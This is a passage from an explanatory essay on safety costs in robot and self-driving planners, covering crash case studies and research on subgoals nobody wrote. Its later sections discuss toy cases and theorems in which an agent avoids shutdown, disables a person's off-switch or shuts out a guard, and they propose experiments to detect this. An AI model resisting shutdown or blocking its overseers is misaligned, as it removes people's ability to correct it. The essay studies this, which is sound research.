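For convex problems that meet some technical conditions, this penalty is exact if $w > \max_i \lambda_i$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the minimum task cost would fall if engineers relaxed limit $i$ slightly. In the corridor, $\lambda$ is 2, and a weight of exactly 2 is also enough.

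In MPC, the multipliers change with the situation. If the customer stands 5 metres away instead of 2, $\lambda$ rises to 8, and a weight of 3 no longer holds the robot at the line. Engineers therefore need a weight that is high enough for every state the machine might reach. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) addresses this problem for bounded sets of states.

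The same thing can happen in the crowded room from earlier, where a contact weight of 30 sent the robot around the edge. Going through the gap saved 2 seconds but added 0.1 expected contacts, so any weight above 20 was enough to keep the robot out of it. If furniture lengthens the path around the edge from 6 seconds to 8, the robot goes through the gap, because the same cost function now gives 8 for the edge and 7 for the gap (4 seconds plus 30 × 0.1 for contacts).

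In LeCun's architecture, fixing the guardrail's weight would not be enough, because the configurator could still override the guardrail by raising the weight on another cost term. Designers would also have to limit how much a violation could lower the weighted cost of any task. That may be feasible for a robot with a short horizon and a bounded cost, but it is harder if the planner relies on a learned critic whose output nobody has bounded.

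Choosing an enormous weight to cover every case can make the controlled system behave worse, as Wills and Heath show with an example of a large linear term in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*. They propose that the controller first check whether any plan can satisfy the limits, then solve a control problem based on the result. Large penalties can also disrupt the search, as they did on the Georgia Tech car.

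### When every plan breaks a rule

A hard constraint has no weight, so the planner cannot trade it off against the task. But suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from everybody, and somebody steps out of a doorway 0.8 metres away. Every plan now starts with a violation, so the planner returns no action just when the person most needs the robot to respond sensibly. Feasibility proofs rule this out only for disturbances that the designers allowed for. *Optimal prioritized infeasibility handling in model predictive control* (2001) starts from the premise that all practical MPC systems need some way to recover from infeasibility.

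How a planner recovers from violating a constraint is a safety decision. In 1999 the control engineers Pierre Scokaert and James Rawlings discussed the conflict between ending a violation quickly and keeping it small. One method finds the earliest time from which the machine can satisfy the constraint for good, and ignores the constraint until then. Another penalises the size of the violation.

The robot in the doorway might restore the 1-metre distance in one second by driving past the person, coming within 0.3 metres of them. Or it might back away slowly, which takes three seconds but never brings it closer than 0.8 metres. A planner that minimises recovery time would drive past, while one that heavily penalises the largest violation would back away, which most people would prefer. "Stay 1 metre away" doesn't determine which manoeuvre is better, so the designers also have to specify what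 the robot should do when the distance falls below 1 metre.

### Ranking the rules

Another remedy is to rank the rules instead of weighting them. The planner first minimizes violation of the top rule, then uses each lower rule only to choose among plans that tie on all the rules above it. *Optimal prioritized infeasibility handling* applies this idea to MPC by relaxing constraints in order of priority.

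Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a more flexible version for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. Rules are ranked, but two rules can have equal rank or no defined order between them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranking rule that $y$ violates more.

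Rulebooks don't treat any situation as infeasible, because a car that can't obey every rule still has to do something. The rules therefore measure the degree of violation. If a speed rule recorded only whether the car had exceeded 45 kilometres per hour, slowing down afterwards would not reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues instead suggest measuring how long the car was above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so that the car slows down as much as it can even when it can't avoid the impact.

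Researchers tested the approach on the planner of a research car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. They fed the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and approaching slowly. They also limited the car's braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When one rule covered all collisions and scored them by impact speed, the planner swerved into the other lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was driving on the wrong side of the road.

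The ranking worked as written, but it led the planner to choose a faster impact to avoid blame. No amount of extra speed could have changed the decision, because in a ranking no improvement on a lower rule can make up for a worse result on a higher one. Censi and colleagues argue that the public should set such priorities through regulation instead of leaving them to engineers.

Strict rankings can also make a robot useless. Suppose the delivery robot's top rule is to avoid contact with people. If the safest route has an expected contact count of 0.001 and standing still has a count of zero, the robot will never set off, however urgent the delivery. The designers could make the planner ignore any risk below a threshold, but they would again have to choose a number.

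The rulebook can still involve weights, because its designers can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In another test, the car had to change lanes near a junction, and its path depended on a constant that set the balance between changing lanes too late and turning too sharply.

The rulebook in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They also showed that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing order of outcomes only if it goes at the bottom of the priority order. A safety rule that engineers write after an accident will usually belong near the top, where it can change the car's behaviour in situations they had already tested.

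Rankings still serve LeCun's purposes better than weights, because no increase in the task's weight can make a lower rule override a higher one. They suit systems whose designers can say what matters most and can measure it.

### Robots that stop short of the goal

A safety term can work as intended and still leave the robot stuck. Roboticists encountered this problem with potential fields, in which the goal attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. In 1991 Yoram Koren and Johann Borenstein described the method's main faults. A robot can get trapped where the forces cancel, for example inside a U-shaped obstacle. It may also fail to pass through a gap that is wide enough for it, because the obstacles on both sides push it back, and it can oscillate in narrow passages.

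Control barrier functions are a more modern method with stronger guarantees. A function $h$ is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the danger area. The robot may approach the edge, but the allowed speed of approach falls to zero as it gets there. For a robot that can move in any direction, a simple version of the controller chooses the velocity $u$ at each instant by solving

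$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u\|^2 + p\,\delta^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V\cdot u \le -V + \delta, \qquad \nabla h\cdot u \ge -h$$

$V$ measures how far the robot is from its goal, and the first constraint requires $V$ to decrease. The slack variable $\delta$ lets the robot fall short of this requirement, with a penalty set by $p$. The safety constraint has no slack variable, so the robot must satisfy it even if that means less progress toward the goal.

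Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed that such a robot can come to rest in the wrong place (*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*). In their example, the goal is at (0, 0) and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The distance function is $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$, which penalises sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance. A straight path from (4, 4) to the goal would miss the obstacle, but a robot starting there moves sideways first, which brings it above the obstacle. It then descends to the top of the circle, at (0, 4.5), and stays there.

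At the top of the circle, the goal lies straight down and the safety constraint forbids any downward movement. Sliding sideways doesn't help at first, because the goal function $V$ rises from 10.1 to 10.5 when the robot slides half a unit to the right along the edge. If $V$ penalised both directions equally, the same slide would lower it to 9.9, and any small nudge would free the robot. The trap therefore comes from the shape of $V$ as well as the safety constraint, and a reviewer who checked each separately would find nothing wrong with either.

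This controller considers only the present instant, so it is not a model-predictive planner. A planner that looked far enough ahead could find its way around. But the robot has to travel about 2.7 units along the edge before $V$ drops below its value at the top. A planner that minimizes the final value of $V$ will also stay put if its horizon covers less distance than that.

Reis and colleagues fix the trap by rotating the goal function as the robot nears the obstacle. An extra constraint keeps the direction towards lower $V$ from lining up with the direction into the obstacle. In their simulations, every robot then reached the goal. However, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) points out that Reis and colleagues only assume the modified problem always has a solution. Tan and Dimarogonas offer another modification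 that needs no extra assumptions. It removes every unwanted resting point that is not on the edge of a danger area, but only one of the types that occur on an edge. It also guarantees that a robot starting near enough to the goal will settle there.

A similar problem can arise when a robot predicts where people might move. Suppose two people are standing side by side in a corridor 4 metres wide, one 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. The robot will reach them in two seconds, and its model allows each person to move in any direction at up to half a metre per second. By then, each could be anywhere in a circle 2 metres wide. Together the circles span the corridor, so the robot finds no safe way through and stops, even though the people would probably step aside.

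In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem. They argued that predicting each person's movements better would not be enough to solve it, because people in a crowd make room for one another, and the robot has to expect them to make room for it too. Trautman and other colleagues later compared planners in 488 runs through dense crowds in a university cafeteria. Their best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

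The collision term therefore worked better when the robot's model of people was less pessimistic. But the robot then depends on people to react, and someone looking at a phone may not. Designers can't set the robot's caution through the collision term alone, because the same term can make the robot freeze or send it into a crowd, depending on how the robot predicts people will behave.

### A delay before braking: Tempe, 2018

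On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of the seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
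|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Unknown object or vehicle, alternately | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; began a one-second delay |
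| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system reacted late because of errors in perception and prediction. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it also discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily across the road.

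The software then followed explicit rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, which gave it time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

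If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the car would only slow down gradually and sound an alert. Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make an impact less severe. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

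The delay was a safeguard against needless emergency braking, and it took precedence over the safeguard against collisions. The limits on braking then acted as hard constraints. No allowed action could prevent the collision, and the fallback gave almost no weight to the car's speed when it hit her. A rule based on the energy of the impact, like the one Censi and colleagues suggest, would have favoured braking.

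Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision. The limit on how quickly braking could build up was 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20. With the new limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

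Uber also removed the delay, allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. When the company ran the sensor data through the revised software, the software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

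The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also found that the ban on emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing riskier. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving, which removed a check that did not depend on these rules.

### A pull-over with a person under the car: San Francisco, 2023

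On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The pull-over was a safety manoeuvre meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

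Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software responded differently to different types of collision. It misclassified the taxi's collision as a side collision, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an immediate emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop.

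The software had intermittently lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, but Exponent did not attribute the taxi's decision to move to its failure to classify her. After a collision, the rules cautiously treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The error was in the software's estimate of her position. One of the taxi's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't connect them with the person the taxi had hit. The taxi stopped because a mismatch between one wheel's rotation and the others' triggered a separate fault response. Without that, it could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

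Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for a remote operator before moving. The remote team connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. He recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. Under this rule, uncertainty alone would have kept the taxi still, even without a correct diagnosis of the collision. The rule would also leave more cars stopped in traffic.

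The published evidence on the two crashes is limited. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the two documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's analysis is also heavily redacted. Neither it nor the NTSB's account of the Uber car shows that the vehicle used pure MPC or gives a cost function with weights. The crashes are evidence about explicit safety rules in complex driving systems, but they can't show whether a planner traded someone's safety for a faster trip.

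Both cases bear on LeCun's expectation that engineers can make written guardrails dependable by testing and revising them. Investigators could trace the behaviour to particular rules, which the companies could change within months. But the rules also relied on a wrong description of the scene, and the engineers learned how the rules could fail only after someone had died or been seriously injured.

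Cruise's later recalls also show how hard it is to balance one guardrail against another. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, a taxi might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. In August 2024 it recalled the software in all its US vehicles because they could brake unexpectedly. NHTSA lists a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead as one of the causes, which is the kind of false alarm that Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent.

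## Do planners adopt harmful subgoals that nobody wrote?

Planners constantly adopt subgoals that nobody wrote, and most are harmless, like taking a taxi to the airport. The clearest troubling cases come from simulated cars that can predict how human drivers will react to them. Some of these cars cut in front of drivers and rely on them to brake, although their objectives include nothing about braking. For more serious subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, the evidence is mostly toy problems and theorems.

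### Cars that make other drivers move

Self-driving cars usually predict where other vehicles will go and plan to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead gave a simulated car a model of how a driver would respond to each of its possible plans. They fitted a reward function to recorded human driving and assumed that the other driver would choose the best response to whatever the car did. If $u_R$ is the car's plan and $u_H^*(u_R)$ is the driver's predicted response, the car solves

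$$\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

The car can then improve its own score by changing what the person does.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's (2017) dissertation, describes three scenarios in which the basic objective rewarded speed and penalised collisions. The researchers added a term for a particular effect on the other driver and left the planner to find a way to cause it.

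| What the added term rewarded | What the planner found |
|---|---|
| The other driver slows down | Merge in front of them |
| The other driver moves to one side | Block two lanes, leaving only the third |
| The other driver crosses the intersection first | Back up slightly |

People wrote the goal of influencing the driver in all three scenarios, so only the methods were new. The car at the intersection backed up because its reward was higher if the person went first. Dragan (2017) notes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that backing up also made crossing safer for the person.

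Ten licensed drivers then tried the scenarios in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When the objective included the extra term, they drove more slowly, moved to the intended side and crossed first significantly more often. They didn't behave exactly as the model predicted, and each met only one planning car, over a short stretch of road.

The car also influenced people without being asked to. When its objective was to reach its destination quickly, it merged ahead of the other driver and relied on that driver to brake. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows that it merged behind when it treated the driver as a moving obstacle. Making the driver brake had become a subgoal because the car's model included the driver's reaction.

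Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, found the same behaviour with a planner whose cost function covered only the car's own safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. In simulation, the car squeezed into small gaps and turned left across oncoming traffic, forcing another driver to brake. They argue that as planners get better at predicting people, the cost function has to capture more of what designers want. This pattern is what one would expect from Russell's argument about omitted variables.

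Their remedy, though, was the kind that LeCun recommends. They added a courtesy term to the cost:

$$\max\{0,\; C_H(u_R) - C_H^{alt}\}$$

$C_H(u_R)$ is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{alt}$ is what that cost would have been in an alternative situation. As the weight on this term increased, the car left larger gaps and waited for the other driver before turning left.

The designers still had to choose which alternative to compare the car's behavior with. When a person wanted to make a right turn in front of the car, the car slowed down if the alternative was an empty road. If the alternative was the car keeping its current speed, the car went first, because the person would have had to wait anyway. Sun and colleagues also found that a courteous car might adopt another subgoal that nobody wrote, blocking a third vehicle to make room for the person.

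In her dissertation, Sadigh rewarded a car for finding out whether the other driver was paying attention, as well as for driving safely. The planner nudged into the person's lane, braked in front of them or crept into the intersection, because attentive and distracted people react differently to these moves. In a study with eight drivers, who played a phone game when they were supposed to be distracted, this worked better than passive observation. The car held back when it judged somebody to be distracted. But Sadigh reports that the basic trade-off between safety and progress was not good enough, and sometimes led to dangerously close passes and even collisions.

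Unwritten subgoals can also help other people. When the car had to determine whether a driver wanted to merge, it slowed down and moved aside to observe the driver's response. The driver merged sooner, although the objective did not reward helping.

### Relying on people to yield

A car that merges because it predicts another driver will brake risks a collision if that driver doesn't. In one trial in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), a car edged towards the lane divider because it predicted that a human driver would yield. The human kept accelerating, so the car replanned and braked. Replanning can prevent a collision only while the car still has room to back out.

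The prediction can go wrong even if the model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose that half of all drivers are patient and yield 95% of the time when somebody merges in front of them, while the rest yield 30% of the time. Human drivers can often tell who is patient, so 90% of the merges in the data are in front of patient drivers. A model trained on this data will predict that drivers yield to about 89% of merges. But if a planner uses that figure and merges in front of drivers at random, only about 63% of them will yield.

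Statisticians call the higher figure a conditional prediction and the lower one an interventional prediction. In 2022 Chen Tang, Wei Zhan and Masayoshi Tomizuka argued that planners need the interventional kind. A conditional model predicts what others will do given the car's whole future path. If that path includes a completed merge, the model can predict that the other driver will let the car in, because human drivers rarely complete a merge otherwise. But the other driver can respond only to what the car has done so far. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka proposed a test that detects when a model's predictions depend on the car's later moves, although passing it does not show that a planner is safe.

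Some planners make a related assumption deliberately. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) describes one that predicts what another driver would do if the car were absent, then attributes any difference in the driver's behavior to the car's presence. The paper acknowledges that the driver might be braking for somebody three cars ahead, but treats the assumption as a useful approximation. The planner may therefore overestimate the car's influence on other drivers.

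LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention, so his design calls for the right kind of prediction. But a model trained on recordings of people who chose when to act won't necessarily learn to predict what an intervention would do. The engineers would also need either data from a car that sometimes merged regardless of who was beside it, which is dangerous to collect, or a good account of why people merged when they did.

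### The coffee robot

Influencing other drivers is one example of a more general pattern. Whatever a machine is supposed to do, it will usually do it better if it keeps running, has more resources and faces less interference. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals.

Russell and LeCun argued about this question on Facebook in 2019, in a thread later reposted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun had shared an opinion piece in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person has a small chance of switching it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal plan includes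 pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interruption is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms. In this example, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough to make it not worthwhile. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers could change the objective whenever they found bad behaviour. He thought such subgoals would be much weaker than drives that people build in.

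Russell's best point is that a machine can act as if it had drives for survival or power even if nobody gave it those drives. This weakens LeCun's claim that such a drive would appear only if people wrote it in. LeCun's strongest objection is that the toy problem has almost nothing in its objective, while real designers can add terms and learn from mistakes. But a penalty for pressing the button works only if someone has thought of the button or has seen a robot press it without disastrous results.

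LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's maximising of clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped once the side effects became clear, and took this as evidence that people correct bad objectives. Russell replied that a capable company had still given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave people less time to react.

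LeCun also argued that existing AI systems could not depart from their trained behaviour, because they optimised an objective only during training. This argument doesn't help his own proposal, because the planners he describes would also optimise an objective after training.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner later complained, in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that nobody in the thread had asked the right question, which in his view was how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given the environment and the objectives an agent might have.

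### What the option-keeping theorem shows

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to answer that question mathematically. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, and agents that follow an optimal policy, meaning one that earns the most reward possible. Roughly, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different reward functions:

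$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can earn from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over a range of reward functions. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next state matters, and when it is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

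Suppose a robot at a junction can enter either a switched-off state, which it can never leave, or a hallway that leads to three rooms, where it can stay indefinitely. If the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the place where it ends up matters, so it should accept shutdown only if the switched-off state has the highest reward of the four. If the four rewards were all different and assigned at random, the robot would accept shutdown a quarter of the time. With 99 rooms, it would do so 1% of the time.

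Turner and colleagues prove a general version. The rewards in any reward function can be rearranged among the states in many ways. If one action keeps open a copy of all the options that another offers, plus some more, it is optimal for at least as many of these arrangements as the other action, subject to some conditions on the environment. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for agents that maximise average reward. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

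The theorem doesn't show that a planner with a short horizon will seek power. The shutdown result is for average reward over unlimited time, and the tendency can disappear when future reward has no weight. At $\gamma=0$, the robot at the junction compares only the hallway with the switched-off state, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward. Looking five seconds ahead differs slightly from heavy discounting, but a planner that does so also ignores most of the value of its options.

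The result also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but engineers choose which rewards to use. A delivery robot whose reward is highest when it is parked and switched off has no reason to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good rewards, though they suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also assume optimal behaviour, which no real planner achieves. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. None of this work estimates how often a search over a learned world model would find a power-seeking plan.

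### Longer horizons, broader models and more levels

Suppose the delivery robot's cost is the number of seconds it loses. In 20 seconds it will reach a security guard who stops one robot in five for a minute. The robot is passing a fire door, and closing it would take 5 seconds but keep the guard away.

| Horizon (seconds) | Expected delay from the guard within the horizon | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
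| 15 | 0 | Leave the door open |
| 30 | 2 | Leave the door open |
| 60 | 8 | Close the door |
| 80 | 12 | Close the door |

The subgoal of keeping the guard out appears once the horizon passes 45 seconds, with no change to the cost function. Tests with a 30-second horizon would not have revealed it. With the longest horizon, closing the door saves 7 seconds on average, so a penalty of more than 7 for closing fire doors would prevent it. LeCun is right that such a subgoal can be weak, but it is as strong as the advantage it brings, so the same penalty would be far too small if the guard held robots for an hour.

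A short horizon gives less protection if the planner has a learned terminal cost. The critic in LeCun's architecture might learn to predict delays when doors near guards are open, and the robot could then close the door even if it planned only ten seconds ahead.

Whether a planner adopts a harmful subgoal depends as much on its world model as on its horizon. If the model doesn't represent the guard, or doesn't predict that a closed door will stop the guard, the planner has no reason to close the door. Likewise, the merging car relied on the other driver to brake only when its model included that driver's reactions. This may partly explain the good record of narrow industrial controllers, which model temperatures and flows but not people they could obstruct. LeCun hopes to build models of almost any complex system, which would remove that protection.

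A hierarchy would lengthen the effective horizon further. The upper level might plan the whole delivery and give the lower level the subgoal of being on the far side of a closed door. LeCun would put guardrails at each level, but a lower-level guardrail against hitting people would not block this subgoal. The upper level would have to recognise that shutting out a guard is harmful, and LeCun himself says its predictions contain less detail than the lower level's.

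### Penalties for side effects

Because designers can't list every harmful subgoal, some researchers have tried to penalise large effects in general. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such method, relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline. Breaking a vase, for example, incurs a penalty because no later action can restore it.

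As with the courtesy term, the penalty's effect depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The first baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, so the vase would have broken. To match that baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed the problem, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway. Relative reachability also penalises only lost options, so it does not directly penalise a robot for disabling its off-switch to keep more options open.

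Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with other colleagues, also counts gains. It adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could pursue an extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Closing the fire door would incur a penalty if it made the robot better able to reach many other goals. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds with fragile patterns of cells. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects. These agents followed trained policies, though a planner could calculate a similar penalty with its world model.

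The penalty measures only the agent's own abilities, which is a known weakness. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second machine to act for it while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged. A delivery robot can't build such a machine, but the more capable systems that worry Russell might be able to.

### An experiment on a world-model planner

A direct test would put a planner with a learned world model in a simulated building with doors, movable objects and people who sometimes press a stop button. The task cost and guardrails would stay fixed and not mention the button. The world model's training data would include examples of people stopping robots. Some of those stops would have to be random so that the model could learn what stopping does.

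Researchers would then vary the horizon and count how often the robot blocked the button, avoided the people near it or shut them out. They would also need a control in which pressing the button had no effect on the task. If the robot got in people's way just as often in the control, the cause would be clumsiness rather than a subgoal. They should judge every plan by what happened in the simulator, since a plan to block the button might work only in the world model.

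The next step would be to penalise whatever interference appeared and run the planner again, with a longer horizon and a second planning level. LeCun's view would gain support if a few such penalties ended the interference and it did not return as the planner improved. If the robot stopped blocking the button but began to lure people away from it, and each upgrade produced another form of interference, the results would favour Russell's view.

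## Do planners exploit errors in their world models?

A plan can have the lowest predicted cost because it is good or because the world model underestimates its cost, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. Recent tests covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, searching for longer made the planner fail on at least one in seven of the problems it had solved with a shorter search.

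### Why search favours underestimated costs

Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the lowest one, which is typically about 1.5 below the true cost. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where the option with the best forecast tends to disappoint. In its figures, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, the average gap rises from 0.56 for two options to 1.54 for ten. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a gap of about 2.9 for 300 plans, a common number for one round of the cross-entropy method (CEM), and 3.8 for the 9,000 plans in 30 rounds.

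If all the plans are equally good, the only harm is the disappointment. It does more harm when there are many bad plans and one good one. Suppose the delivery robot has one good plan with a true cost of 6, and every other plan has a true cost of 9.

| Bad plans tried | Lowest predicted cost among them, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 6.1 |
| 9,000 | 5.2 |

The good plan's predicted cost is 6 on average. With the same cost function and model, the planner usually picks the good plan when there are ten bad ones, picks it about half the time when there are 300, and usually picks a bad one when there are 9,000.

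Real errors are less independent than this, because similar plans tend to share errors. An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change the choice. Smith and Winkler found that the effect shrinks when errors are positively correlated or when the options differ more in true value. But CEM draws each round of samples around the best plans from the previous round, so it can home in on an error instead of finding it by luck.

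### Early remedies

One remedy is to plan with several models at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) trained five neural networks on different random samples of the same data. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data is scarce. The planner averaged predicted rewards across the networks, so a plan with a high predicted reward from only one of them lost much of its advantage. On the simulated running robot Half Cheetah, the method needed an eighth as much data as a leading reinforcement learning algorithm.

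Averaging did not protect the planner against a stronger search. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues trained models of this kind on Half Cheetah and replaced CEM with a more efficient gradient search, which failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. They also showed a case in which the true return fell as the search went on, while the predicted return stayed high.

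In another test, they planned how to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor without letting the pressure exceed 300 kilopascals. When they ran the plan, the reactor behaved very differently from the model's prediction and the pressure went over the limit.

Boney and colleagues penalized trajectories unlike those in the training data because the model is more likely to be wrong about them. With this penalty, the gradient search worked, and CEM's average score rose from 10,955 to 12,967, though scores varied widely between runs. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar plans that would work.

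### What happens as the search goes on

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on three released world models: DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. LeCun co-wrote the papers behind all three. The planner's cost is again the distance to a goal image in latent space. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round of search, always from the same starting state, rather than testing only the finished plan. They then calculated the true cost by applying the same formula to the image the simulator reached, and compared it with the predicted cost.

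The clearest decline came with DINO-WM on a task called Wall, where an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. Plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of CEM, 39% after the standard 30 rounds, and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost began to rise after round 11.

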